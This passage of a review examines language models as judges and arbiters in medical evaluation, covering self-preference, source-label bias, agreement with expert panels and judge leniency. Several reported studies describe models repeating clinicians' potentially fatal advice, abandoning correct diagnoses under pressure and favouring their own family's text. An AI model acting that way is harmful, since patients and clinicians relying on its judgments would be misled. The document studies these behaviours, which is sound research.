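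The diabetes study *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (Guo, Lai and colleagues, 2026) compared a system built on GPT-5.1 with six senior UK specialists. The specialists answered questions about patients' glucose readings as if writing to the patient, then rated one another's answers and the AI's without being told which were which. The AI averaged 4.37 out of 5 and the specialists 3.58. The AI's lead was largest for empathy, at 1.06 points, but it also led by 0.56 points on clinical accuracy.

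The AI's answers averaged 211 words and the specialists' 73, although the researchers had suggested 150 to 250. Word count did not explain the difference in overall scores, but the lengths were so far apart that a statistical adjustment can't easily separate length from authorship. The raters also guessed the source correctly in 81% of ratings, so withholding the names did not really hide who wrote each answer. Agreement between individual raters was only 0.09 for clinical accuracy and 0.32 for empathy, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement). The AI's lead on accuracy therefore rests on judgments that varied a lot between specialists.

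Experts can also disagree among themselves about AI text. Sevgi, Antaki and colleagues (2025), in *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology*, tested Google's medical system AMIE on 100 written eye cases. They turned its bulleted output into prose and removed signs of its origin. Nine ophthalmologists then compared each answer with one by the doctor who had written the case. They preferred AMIE's answer in 52.7% of comparisons overall, but residents preferred it in 67%, fellows in 55% and consultants, the most senior group, in 36%.

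Before seeing any AI output, the residents had put the correct diagnosis first in 90% of cases and the consultants in 83%, so we can't assume the residents' preference came from knowing too little to see through the AI's prose. Sevgi and colleagues think that residents liked AMIE's comprehensiveness while consultants wanted a more focused answer. Several raters complained that its lists of tests and treatments were too long. Each grade had only three doctors, so the difference may also partly reflect individual taste.

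In the Rwandan study, the clinicians, by contrast, favored human answers. Their odds of giving a higher score were 2.65 times as high for answers by fellow clinicians as for AI answers. Williams and colleagues treat this as a human bias, more severe than any model's preference for answers from its own model family. It could be, but the clinicians may also have noticed that their colleagues' answers suited local conditions better.

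### The gap between models and experts

A model's preference for AI text is therefore a bias only to the extent that it exceeds the preference of qualified experts judging the same pairs. The measured bias depends on which experts are used. If a model had chosen AMIE's answer in 67% of the eye cases, it would look unbiased compared with the residents but biased by 31 points compared with the consultants.

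*Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) compares the preferences of clinicians and language models on medical text. For each of 35 hospital stays, a person wrote one discharge summary and the model Qwen3-235B wrote another in a matching format. Four clinicians compared each pair on five criteria, such as which was better organised, giving 175 majority decisions. They favoured the human summary in 84.6% of decisions and the AI's in 7.4%, with the rest tied. The researchers then replaced the clinicians with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which had matched the experts comparatively well when its prompt included example judgments. It favoured the AI's summary in 33.7% of decisions.

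The gap is 26 points. One of the five criteria was which summary seemed human-written, which doesn't measure quality, but leaving it out would barely change the result. If the clinicians correctly identified the human-written summary in all 35 pairs, the gap on the other four criteria is 27 points.

However, guessing may explain this gap better than favouritism does. As with the smallest Qwen judge, it can produce a gap on its own when one side deserves few wins, and the published percentages suggest that something like this happened. The judge changed 73 of the clinicians' 175 verdicts, including all 14 ties, and chose the AI's summary 59 times in all. These totals mean it overturned at least 7 of the 13 verdicts that had favoured the AI, but only about a third of the 148 that had favoured the human.

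If we treat the clinicians' verdicts as the truth, the judge upheld the AI in at most 46% of the cases where the AI was right (s) and the human in 65% to 69% of the cases where the human was right (t). Its arbiter bias was therefore negative, meaning it was worse at recognising a good AI summary than a good human one. Thirteen decisions are far too few to show that it favours humans. But the same judge can have a 26-point gap in preference and no detectable arbiter bias toward the AI, so a study that reports only the preference gap could easily mislead a hospital.

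Pakull and colleagues believe that the judges share a preference for the surface features of AI text. They argue against self-recognition as the explanation because, when the order of the two summaries changed, other judges switched to the AI's summary more often than did the Qwen model that had written it. This test seems to mix two effects, though, since a judge that favours whichever summary comes first will also switch to the AI's when it moves into first place.

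Guessing by the model can't explain the results for product descriptions, because guessing moves a judge's rate of choosing the AI's text toward 50%. People chose the AI's description 36% of the time and GPT-4 chose it 89% of the time, a gap of 53 points. Guessing also can't explain the results for abstracts written by GPT-4, where the model's rate was further from 50% than people's, although the gap was only 12 points.

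## What changes when the arbiter is told who gave each answer

The judges discussed so far mostly weren't told who gave each answer. In practice, an arbiter often knows, as the pairs in the London screening study did. When a language model knows, it usually shifts toward the human's answer, which counteracts any preference for AI prose.

Knowing who gave each answer can be useful, since it is rational to lean slightly toward the AI when the AI is the better reader. Most labelling experiments, however, have found a lean toward the human.

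### Invented sources on unchanged answers

The simplest way to measure the effect of a label is to change it and keep the answers the same. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose the better text in each of 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions from a Reddit forum and 100 pairs of short stories. People wrote all the texts, but the prompt attributed each one to a human author, a human expert, a large language model (LLM) or an unknown source. The researchers then swapped the two labels in each pair.

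For example, GPT-4o chose the first story in 78% of pairs when the labels read "human" and "LLM", and in 62% when they were the other way round, a shift of 16 points. The table gives the shift toward the first-named label, in percentage points:

| Labels | GPT-4o, answers | GPT-4o, stories | Gemini, answers | Gemini, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human over LLM | 4 | 16 | 6 | 22 |
| Human over unknown | 7 | 14 | 3 | 6 |
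| LLM over unknown | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Expert over unknown | 18 | not tested | not tested | not tested |

From most to least trusted, the order was therefore expert, human, LLM, unknown. The expert's first place is the least certain position, because no pair compared an expert with an ordinary human. It is inferred from GPT-4o's shift of 18 points for experts, compared with 7 for humans.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six judges. On stories, the "human" label beat the "LLM" label by 7 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 11 for Llama 3, 16 for GPT-4o, 25 for both Qwen3 and Claude 3 Haiku, and 45 for Gemma 3. On factual answers, the shift was 6 or 7 points for GPT-4o, Gemini, Qwen3 and Llama. Swapping "male" and "female" labels moved verdicts by up to 6 points in either direction with no consistent pattern, so a 6-point shift in one model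 is weak evidence on its own. However, the shifts on factual answers all favoured the "human" label.

These are also net figures. If swapping the labels changes ten verdicts in favour of the human label and six against it, the net shift is four, although sixteen verdicts changed.

The judges gave a short reason for each verdict. No reason mentioned the source label in the first study, and at most 2% did for any judge in the second, so someone auditing the judges by reading their reasons would have missed the effect of authorship almost entirely. The judges did mention other labels. On factual answers, Qwen3 cited an invented date in 57% of its reasons and an author's education in 76%. An earlier paper, *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), similarly describes a judge openly preferring answers with citations, even fake ones.

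### Hidden, correct and swapped labels

Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, compared real human and AI writing under three conditions. They used 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial anecdote in many styles, and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. Thirteen models and 556 people chose the passage that better matched the intended style. In a second study, 14 models judged passages by all 14 of them against Queneau's. The table shows how often each group chose the AI's passage:

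| Judges | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| 13 models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |
| 14 models, second study | 54.5% | 39.9% | 65.7% |

In the first study, swapping the correct labels shifted the models' judgments by 34 points and the people's by 14. The effect was similar with the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", so Queneau's fame does not explain it.

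In the second study, swapping the labels reversed the verdict in 32.5% of 5,846 comparisons. Some verdicts would have reversed without the swap, because models do not always give the same verdict twice. But the net shift of 26 points implies that about nine in ten reversals favoured whichever text had the human label. The models' reasons changed too, as when Claude Sonnet 4 praised Queneau's invented science-fiction vocabulary under correct labels but called it excessive when his text was labelled as an AI's.

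One exercise banned the letter "e", a rule anyone could check. GPT-4's version broke it nine times. The models still chose that version 64% of the time when it was labelled as human-written, compared with 29% when it was labelled correctly.

The models in *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) were much steadier. When GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the logic of news comments, their ratings did not differ significantly between any two source labels. The 505 people in the study rated fallacious comments at 3.35 out of 5 when they thought a human had written them, and 2.53 when they thought an AI had. Labels may matter less when an arbiter can test the reasoning and does so. Models have well-known trouble with individual letters, which may be why the "e" rule gave so little protection.

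The newest evidence also points to a smaller average effect. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) had GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon score 90 AI-written texts from 0 to 10, changing only the filename. Texts scored 0.11 to 0.13 points lower when the filename named ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini than when it named a person, a difference that would change only close decisions.

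Telling a model that a text is its own can raise the score it gives. Chae and colleagues found that models gave selections of story elements an average of about 4.9 when they were labelled as the judge's own and 4.5 when they were labelled as another model's, regardless of who had made them. But naming the authors slightly reduced self-preference among the medical judges that Ansari and colleagues studied. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) reports that the preference score for Claude's text fell from 60% under its true label to 18% when it was labelled as Gemini's.

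### Trust in words and in bets

A model's stated trust in human experts may not match its choices. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, asked eight 2024 models to rate their trust in a human expert and an algorithm on 27 tasks, from diagnosis to recommending music. Every model gave the human a higher average trust rating, by 5 to 31 points out of 100.

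The researchers then showed the models ten past predictions from each party and their outcomes. One party had been right 90% of the time and the other 50%, and the model had to bet $100 on one of them. This time, most models favored the algorithm. The published regression implies that the larger models chose the better predictor about 97% of the time when it was the algorithm, but only 68% of the time when it was the human. This preference disappeared when both parties were called algorithms.

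In January 2026, Bo and colleagues repeated the tests with GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Llama 4 models. On average, the models now said they trusted the human and the algorithm nearly equally, though they rated the algorithm higher more often than chance would predict. The larger models bet correctly over 99% of the time when the algorithm was better and about 96% of the time when the human was, and their remaining lean toward the algorithm was statistically borderline. Current models can evidently use a clear track record, but arbiters seldom get one and also have to assess the answers.

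### Echoing the expert

An arbiter usually sees an expert's opinion as well as a label. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested how seeing a clinician's opinion affects models, using 61 published cases and eight models in 21 configurations. Each model first listed possible diagnoses from the case alone. It then saw the case again with the diagnoses and next steps a clinician had proposed, and was told to do its own analysis.

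When the clinician's list contained the correct diagnosis, the models included it 20.4 percentage points more often on average. When the list omitted it, they included it 5.4 points less often, with a drop of 29.8 points for GPT-4o and almost none for Gemini 3 Pro. A model could improve simply by copying the right answer from the clinician's list, and Lopez and colleagues could not separate copying from better reasoning. The models also copied bad advice. Over 20 runs of each case, GPT-4o repeated 78% of the potentially fatal next steps at least once.

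Several things could explain this. A language model generates text that fits everything in its prompt, and repeating a diagnosis that is already there is easier than working one out. Developers also train models on human ratings, which tend to reward agreement. And following an expert is often sensible, because experts are usually right.

Experts' usual accuracy is a much weaker reason to side with them in arbitration, because the AI has already disagreed with the expert in every contested case. The odds of 1.6 to 1 in the worked example take both opinions into account, so an arbiter that then favors the expert because experts are usually right counts the expert's opinion twice. The arbiter should add evidence of its own, for example by checking whether each diagnosis explains the test results.

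Telling GPT-5 that the clinician was not confident restored the correct diagnoses it had lost to bad advice and kept the benefit of good advice. This suggests that GPT-5 had followed the bad advice partly because the clinician seemed confident.

Lopez and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes close to arbitration. After a model had chosen a diagnosis, a clinician argued for a different one. If we treat the model's first choice as the AI's answer, then s is how often it kept a correct diagnosis against a plausible wrong one, and t is how often it accepted the clinician's correction when its own diagnosis was wrong:

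| Model | s | t | Arbiter bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3% | 100% | −0.97 |
| Qwen3-80B, standard | 25% | 94% | −0.68 |
| GPT-5, no extended reasoning | 54% | 86% | −0.32 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 94% | 26% | +0.68 |
| Qwen3-80B, reasoning version | 93% | 12% | +0.82 |

GPT-4o gave way almost every time, while the reasoning version of Qwen3 hardly ever did. Neither distinguished good arguments from bad ones very well. If an arbiter's verdict is unrelated to who is right, s and t add up to 100%. GPT-4o's total is 103% and the reasoning Qwen3's is 105%, compared with 141% for GPT-5 without extended reasoning. Extended reasoning made GPT-5 give way less often and lowered its total to 120%. The comparison is imperfect because the cases a model first gets wrong are probably harder, and because a model defending its own diagnosis is not a neutral third party.

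Asking the clinician for reasons doesn't reliably stop a model from abandoning a correct diagnosis. GPT-5 without extended reasoning did so 46% of the time when the clinician gave reasons for a wrong diagnosis, compared with 17% when the clinician merely asserted it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so less often when the clinician gave reasons (43%, compared with 74% for a bare assertion).

### When a user simply objects

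In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) studied how 14 models responded to objections that contained no new evidence, such as being told that their answer was completely false. Across 32,340 replies, the models kept their original claim in 65%, softened it in 18%, dropped it in 15% and replaced it in under 2%. GPT-5.2 dropped its claim in 0.8% of replies and a small DeepSeek model in 40%. About 96% of first answers to factual questions were correct, so keeping the original claim was usually right on those questions.

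The models apologised, praised the user or otherwise validated the objection in 85% of replies, but 59% of the replies with an explicit apology left the claim unchanged. Anyone using a model as an arbiter should therefore record its verdict as a separate choice instead of inferring it from the tone. When users challenged health advice, 57% of replies referred the matter to an outside authority, often a doctor. That may be good advice for a patient, but it doesn't settle the case when the model is acting as an arbiter.

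### One case, four sets of labels

Suppose the radiologist who cleared the 58-year-old writes one line, "no suspicious finding". The AI writes a neat paragraph describing a small patch in the left breast and recommending recall. A language-model arbiter sees the images and both reports in four separate conversations, which differ only in the labels:

| Condition | Label on radiologist's report | Label on AI's report | Verdict |
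|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | None | None | Recall |
| Correct | Radiologist | AI | Clear |
| Swapped | AI | Radiologist | Recall |
| Both "expert" | Expert | Expert | Recall |

When the labels are hidden, the arbiter prefers the AI's report, for either its content or its style. When labels are shown, it prefers whichever report is labelled as the radiologist's, even if the labels are swapped. Comparing correct with swapped labels gives the clearest measure of label bias, because the label's advantage moves from one report to the other while the text stays the same.

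Even when the labels are hidden, the arbiter might recognise the AI's style and discount its report for it. Labelling both reports "expert" counters that guess without favouring either side, so a change in verdict from the hidden condition would suggest that the arbiter had been guessing the source. Here the two verdicts match, which suggests that the verdict depends on the reports themselves. None of the experiments above included this fourth condition. The nearest is a variation by Bo and colleagues, in which calling the algorithm an "expert algorithm" raised the 2024 models' stated trust in it, but not to the level of their trust in the human expert.

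One case can only illustrate the method. A real test needs many cases, each run several times and in both orders of presentation. It also needs a reference standard, because none of the four verdicts shows whether the woman has cancer.

### When the two pulls cancel

For the 13 models in Haverals and Martin's first study, correct labels divided the odds of choosing the AI's text by about 2.3. If labels had the same effect on GPT-4 in the experiments of Laurito and colleagues, its preference for its own paper abstracts would fall from 77% to 59%, a slight overcorrection compared with the 65% of people who preferred them. Its preference for its own product descriptions would fall from 88% to 76%, which would leave most of the gap between GPT-4 and people, 30% of whom preferred those descriptions.

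Popov measured both own-family bias and the effect of an AI label in the same current models, though only on AI-written texts. Without a source label, GPT-6.1 Sol scored its own family's texts 0.34 points higher than expected, and Gemini 4 Argon scored its own family's 0.55 points higher. An AI label would offset about a third of GPT-6.1 Sol's preference and a quarter of Gemini 4 Argon's. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored its own family's texts 0.28 points lower than expected, so an AI label would add to its bias against them.

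Even when the effects of labels cancel out on average, they may not cancel out in a particular case. On texts Popov had written himself, Claude scored an exam answer 0.75 points higher with its own name in the filename than with a rival's, but scored a book extract 0.56 points lower. Across the 90 AI-written texts, only 18% of the variation that labels caused in Claude's scores was consistent from text to text, compared with a little over 60% for the other two models.

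In the worked example, opposing biases can cancel out and still reduce accuracy. Suppose AI prose dominates in half of the contested cases, giving s = 0.95 and t = 0.50, and the human label dominates in the other half, giving s = 0.50 and t = 0.95. Overall, s and t are both 0.725, so the arbiter bias is 0. Yet final accuracy is about 92.5%, below the 94.1% of the even-handed arbiter and even the 93.6% of the arbiter that favoured the AI throughout. Swapping the labels would reveal the opposing biases, provided the evaluator counts every changed verdict and not just the net shift.

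## How well model judges match expert panels on hard cases

A hospital choosing an arbiter will often find a single figure for how well a model agrees with experts, averaged over all kinds of cases. But an arbiter decides only the contested ones. In the worked example with 4,000 cases, the human and the AI agree on 3,120 and differ on 880. A judge that is right in 95% of the agreed cases and 75% of the contested ones is right in 90.6% overall, but would be wrong in a quarter of the cases it decides as an arbiter.

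Contested cases tend to be hard, since at least one competent reader got each one wrong. Studies that compare model judges with expert panels rarely report results for such cases separately, but several give enough detail to show how agreement changes as cases get harder.

### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose experts mark 100 answers and find 80 right and 20 wrong. A judge that calls every answer right agrees with them 80% of the time. A second judge correctly identifies 72 of the 80 right answers and 12 of the 20 wrong ones, so it agrees with the experts 84% of the time. The two agreement rates are close, although the first judge's verdicts give no information about which answers are right.

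Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this by calculating (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). Goel and colleagues' measure of similarity between models makes the correction in the same way. For kappa, chance agreement is the product of the two raters' shares for each label, added up across labels. For the lazy judge this is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.80, the same as its observed agreement, so kappa is 0. For the careful judge it is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.50.

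The difference matters in practice. Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, trained a judge called PrecepTron to imitate physicians' scores. When they left out a step that balanced high and low scores in the training data, kappa on one task fell from 0.72 to 0.51 while raw agreement hardly changed. The judge had drifted toward giving the commonest scores, much like the lazy judge. (Their kappa is weighted, so a large difference between two scores counts for more than a small one.)

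Kappa has its own weakness, since it depends on how common each label is. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) had ten physicians mark five language models' short answers to medical exam questions. Pairs of physicians agreed on 89% of the answers from a small Google model and 83% of those from a larger one, yet kappa was lower for the small model, at 0.62 against 0.66. Only about 14% of the small model's answers were correct, so two physicians who marked most of them incorrect would often agree by chance.

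Kappa also does not show which side an arbiter's mistakes favour. On the 880 contested cases, the biased arbiter from the worked example (s = 0.95, t = 0.50) has a kappa of 0.49 with the truth. An arbiter with s = 0.62 and t = 0.92 has the same kappa but is biased toward the human.

### Where the experts disagree

Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, provide the clearest evidence that agreement falls on hard cases. For their dataset, UPHELD, professional script writers wrote hundreds of everyday conversations, such as planning a trip or fixing a printer. Language models then wrote alternative versions of individual turns, and five people compared each version with the original. A model judge did the same, either with a yes or no or on a five-point scale. The table shows how often it matched the annotators' most common verdict:

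| Annotators who gave the most common verdict | Yes/no judge | Five-point judge |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 93% | 63% |
| Three or four | 80% | 38% |
| Two | 75.5% | 34% |

The yes/no judge's rate of disagreement rises from 7% to 24.5%. All five annotators agreed on only about a quarter of the data.

Some of this fall isn't due to errors by the judge. When only two of five people chose the winning verdict, that verdict is unreliable, and a judge that differs from it may not be wrong. These are also ordinary conversations rather than expert cases, and disagreement among annotators is not quite the same as disagreement between an expert and an AI. Other kinds of cases probably show a fall too, but its size could be quite different for X-rays or diagnoses.

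Language models show a similar pattern when reading radiology reports. In *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance*, nine models read the conclusions of reports on 29,766 head scans and decided whether each described a bleed. Two radiologists checked 1,726 of the reports, mostly ones where the models' consensus contradicted a commercial bleed detector. They found 236 too vague or incomplete to classify. On the other 1,490, the best model overall, Llama 3.3 70B, recognised 85% of the reports that described a bleed but correctly classified only 72% of those that did not. A common mistake was counting a scalp swelling as bleeding inside the skull.

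By contrast, in an earlier project by Rohren and colleagues, GPT-4o missed a bleed in only one of 200 reports sampled at random from scans that a detector had flagged. The task was nearly the same, and the main difference seems to be how the researchers chose the reports. But the prompts differed too, and a sample of disputed reports over-represents the models' own misreadings, because misreading a report often creates a dispute with the detector. An arbiter's own mistakes would not determine which cases it received, so this comparison probably exaggerates how much worse it would do on disputed cases.

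Philipp and colleagues' data include many answers of the kind an arbiter would see. For most questions, two physicians marked each answer, and an extra physician marked the set if any answer lacked a majority. Of 18,000 answers, 2,770 (15%) had no majority at first, and the extra physician settled 2,537 of them. But the study measured the judges' agreement with physicians on a separate set of 200 questions that all ten physicians had marked, so its headline figures don't show how the judges would have done on the answers that needed a tie-break.

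Physicians could decline to mark an answer if they lacked the expertise, and the median physician did so for 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. The models had the same option, but Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, the two judges that agreed most closely with the physicians, never used it in 19,000 answers each. They may have been right not to, since the study did not test whether passing would have caught their mistakes. But an arbiter that never passes does not flag any answers for a second look.

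Disagreement between several model judges might serve as a substitute warning. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted the second half of the user's last message from 50 medical conversations, so that a careful model would notice something was missing. Four models answered each conversation, and the same four then judged whether each answer had recognised the gap or been too confident. Two independent clinicians and Afrasyab, also a physician, labelled 50 of the 200 answers without seeing the models' verdicts.

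All four model judges approved 31 of these answers. The stricter clinician approved 74% of the 31, and the other clinician 84%. Only two or three judges approved another ten answers, of which the stricter clinician approved two and the other clinician six. Ten answers is a very small sample, but a split among the judges seems like a good reason to involve a person. Unanimous approval is a weaker reason to skip human review, since the stricter clinician rejected about a quarter of those answers.

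### With an answer key and without one

Model judges have matched experts best when they had something close to an answer key. An arbiter doesn't have one.

In Philipp and colleagues' study, the model judges and the physicians all saw the textbook answer to each question, but only as guidance. The judges were scored against the physicians' majority verdict. Gemini 3 Flash had a kappa of 0.694 with that majority. Each physician's agreement with the majority of the other nine averaged 0.709, and 200 questions are too few to distinguish the two figures. The other eight model judges ranged from 0.33 to 0.62.

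Agreeing with a panel's majority is easier than agreeing with a single physician, because a majority vote removes many individual errors. Pairs of physicians averaged a kappa of only 0.61. "As good as a physician" here means about as close to the consensus as a typical panel member, on questions with answers of a few words.

*Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?* (Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues, April 2026) used much richer cases, from 300 patients in South African public hospitals. For each patient, two specialists agreed on a diagnosis and then scored a language model's diagnosis against it. In 30 cases they also scored the ward doctors' diagnosis the same way. A jury of Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 scored the same diagnoses, and a second panel of specialists rescored 30 of the models' diagnoses. Both the jury and the second panel received the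 original specialists' diagnosis and reasoning as the truth.

On the 30 diagnoses that everyone scored, the jury's ranking matched the original specialists' more closely than the second panel's did. The researchers also counted severe errors, where the original specialists considered a diagnosis dangerous and another rater scored it at least three points safer on a five-point scale. The jury made such an error in 4.2% of the dangerous cases and the second panel in 16.7%. The second panel's rate is uncertain because, with so few diagnoses, it must reflect only one or two errors.

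Jury members made eight severe errors between them, and a majority of the jury shared five of those, which limits what voting can fix. The original specialists also made mistakes, such as marking one diagnosis as unsafe for leaving out tuberculosis when the diagnosis had included it. The jury was counted as wrong in that case because the specialists' score was treated as the truth.

Buckley and colleagues collected 9,217 physician scores from seven studies, covering answers from 160 clinicians and nine AI models. They then asked current models to score the answers using the studies' own marking schemes, most of which award points for a known diagnosis or a set list of correct steps. Two scores counted as agreeing if they were within one point on a scale of 0 to 5, or within 10% of the maximum on other scales:

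| Task | Physicians with each other | Closest of three leading models |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing published teaching cases | 92% | 87% (GPT-5) |
| Diagnosing emergency patients | 88% | 91% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Writing consultation notes | 77% | 82% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Explaining a diagnosis step by step | 67% | 68% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Deciding on treatment and next steps | 95% | 84% (Claude Opus 4.6) |

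The last column makes the models look better than they are, because it shows the best model for each task, chosen after the results were known. On explaining a diagnosis, Gemini agreed with physicians 68% of the time, GPT-5 30% and Claude 28%. No model matched the physicians on all five tasks, and a hospital that chose its judge by its results on one task could get poor judgments on another.

Results are worse when there is no answer key. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 620 questions that physicians had asked the medical search tool OpenEvidence, apparently the same questions as in Ansari and colleagues' study of self-preference. A group of 149 physicians, matched to the questions by specialty, compared pairs of unlabelled answers from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. The three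 general-purpose models then judged the same pairs, and whichever answer the specialists preferred was treated as correct.

The models generally agreed with the specialists that OpenEvidence was best, but not on the order of the rest. Feng and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which takes the number of pairs that two rankings put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides the result by the total number of pairs. Ranking four systems on five criteria gives 30 pairs, six for each criterion. Gemini's average tau of 0.467 implies that it ordered 22 of the 30 pairs as the specialists did. Claude matched the specialists on 19 pairs and GPT-5.5, which strongly favoured its own answers, on only 12. Random ordering would match 15 on average. A jury combining the three models matched 14, which is no better than chance and worse than Gemini or Claude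 alone.

Several things weaken this result. The specialists rated Claude and Gemini almost equally on accuracy, so it matters little that the jury put those two in the wrong order. Individual specialists also did not agree closely with one another, with weighted kappas between 0.09 and 0.38. OpenEvidence, which ranked first, ran the survey itself, and only 1.2% of the physicians it emailed completed it. The answers the specialists preferred were also not necessarily correct. Still, a hospital would use evidence like the specialists' verdicts to choose between these tools, and a jury of leading models would have given it a different ranking.

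In a smaller study from law, *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) entered three language models in the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts. Each model had to write a judgment on an unseen case within the candidates' time limit. The official examiners, whose marks were the reference standard, failed all three.

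GPT-4o marked the same papers out of 100, using eight criteria taken from the examiners' documents. Sixty of the points were for applying the right laws and analysing the facts. Its marks often differed from the examiners'. The candidates' typical faults included citing the wrong provisions and arguing poorly, and a judge can only catch a wrong citation if it knows the law or looks it up. Three papers marked by an old model are little evidence about current models, but they do show that a judge can be given the examiners' criteria and still lack their knowledge.

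The studies with and without answer keys differ in other ways too, so the key may not explain the whole gap. For example, preferences between two decent answers are harder to predict than whether an answer contains the right word. But a key would plausibly help, since comparing a diagnosis with the correct one is much easier than working out which of two diagnoses is correct, which is what an arbiter has to do in a contested case.

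### Too lenient or too strict

Judges can also rank answers reasonably well but mark them all too high or too low. In Afrasyab's study, the four judges approved between 66% and 84% of the answers, compared with 52% for the stricter clinician and 70% for the other. All four were significantly more lenient than the stricter clinician, but only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than the other clinician. The clinicians had a kappa of only 0.47 with each other, so how lenient the judges appear depends a lot on which clinician they are compared with.

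The deletions were also crude. Afrasyab found that 24 of the 33 different messages behind these answers broke off mid-word and 14 could still be answered. But bad questions don't fully explain the judges' leniency. On the 28 answers to medical questions that really did lack important information, the gap between the judges and the human majority grew from 21 points to 29.

In Rouillard and colleagues' study, by contrast, the jury marked more harshly than the specialists. In Buckley and colleagues' data, Claude was harsher than physicians on the teaching-case diagnoses, with an average score of 71% against their 88%, but more lenient on the emergency diagnoses, with 82% against 78%. No general rule, such as taking ten points off every model's score, would correct these differences.

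Rouillard and colleagues corrected their jury's scores with isotonic regression, which uses a sample of the specialists' scores to map each jury score to a corrected one. A jury score of 2 might become a 3. The method can stretch or squeeze the scale but never reverses the order of two scores. It removed most of the jury's harshness.

This kind of correction has almost no effect on arbitration, because the winner depends only on which of the two scores is higher. At most, it can turn a narrow win into a tie.

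Leniency matters far more when it applies to only one kind of answer. If the expert says that a diagnosis needs another test and the AI confidently names a disease, a judge that is too lenient toward overconfidence will probably choose the AI's answer. Afrasyab's judges were too lenient toward overconfidence, although they never compared a confident answer with a cautious one.

Training a judge on experts' scores can change how it ranks answers, which rescaling its scores cannot do. Buckley and colleagues built PrecepTron from Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a single processor inside a hospital. They trained it on physicians' scores for between 2 and 46 cases per task. Its agreement with physicians rose by 4 to 15 percentage points across the five tasks, and on three of them it matched or exceeded the agreement between physicians. For step-by-step explanations, training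 on 93 scored answers to two cases raised agreement from 46% to 61%. Giving the original model five scored examples in its prompt did not help consistently.

The gains were uneven. On the emergency cases, raw agreement rose but kappa fell from 0.68 to 0.60. A judge trained partly on AI answers might also learn to reward AI style, which would be a problem for arbitration. Buckley and colleagues checked for this on the step-by-step explanations by training a version of the judge only on human-written answers, and found no sign of it.

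PrecepTron also reproduces the biases of the panel whose scores it learned from, so if that panel scored generously, PrecepTron will too. Buckley and colleagues used it to score GPT-5 on teaching cases cut off after about 40 words. GPT-5 listed the correct diagnosis among ten suggestions in 42% of cases, but put it first in only 12%. Many studies count a correct diagnosis anywhere on the list as a success. An arbiter trained on such scores might favor an AI that listed ten diagnoses over a doctor who gave only one.

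### Systems that come close to arbitration

None of these studies had a model choose, without an answer key, between a clinician's answer and an AI's, and then checked its choice against a verified outcome such as a biopsy. Two include systems that perform part of this task.

In the project on head scans, the language models worked out what the radiologist had concluded from the report, without seeing the scans. The project counted that conclusion as the truth, so the radiologist won every disagreement with the detector. If the language models had read every report perfectly, the system would have had an s of 0, a t of 1 and an arbiter bias of −1, the most extreme possible bias toward the human.

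In this design, the detector can never get credit for a bleed that the radiologist missed, which lowers its measured accuracy. Any radiologist who changed their mind after seeing the detector's result turned a dispute into an agreement, which raises it. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

The choice of language model also changed the result. With the same scans, reports and detector, the correlation between the detector's output and the reports was 0.52 when GPT-4o alone read the reports and 0.57 when all nine models voted.

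Rouillard and colleagues' jury was more useful for contested cases because it helped decide which ones people should look at. Several AI models diagnosed each patient, and the jury scored their diagnoses against the ward doctors'. A low score meant the AI models and the doctors disagreed in a way that could affect the patient's safety. The researchers chose 54% of the 300 cases for specialist review because every AI model had scored poorly on them.

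The specialists rejected the ward's diagnosis in 137 of the 300 cases, more often when the jury's score was lower. A serious disagreement with the AI was therefore a good sign that the ward's diagnosis needed to be reviewed. It did not prove that the AI was right, because the specialists could prefer a third diagnosis. People still made the final decision, and they studied the full case before meeting to agree on a diagnosis.

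## What human arbiters do with AI readings in breast screening

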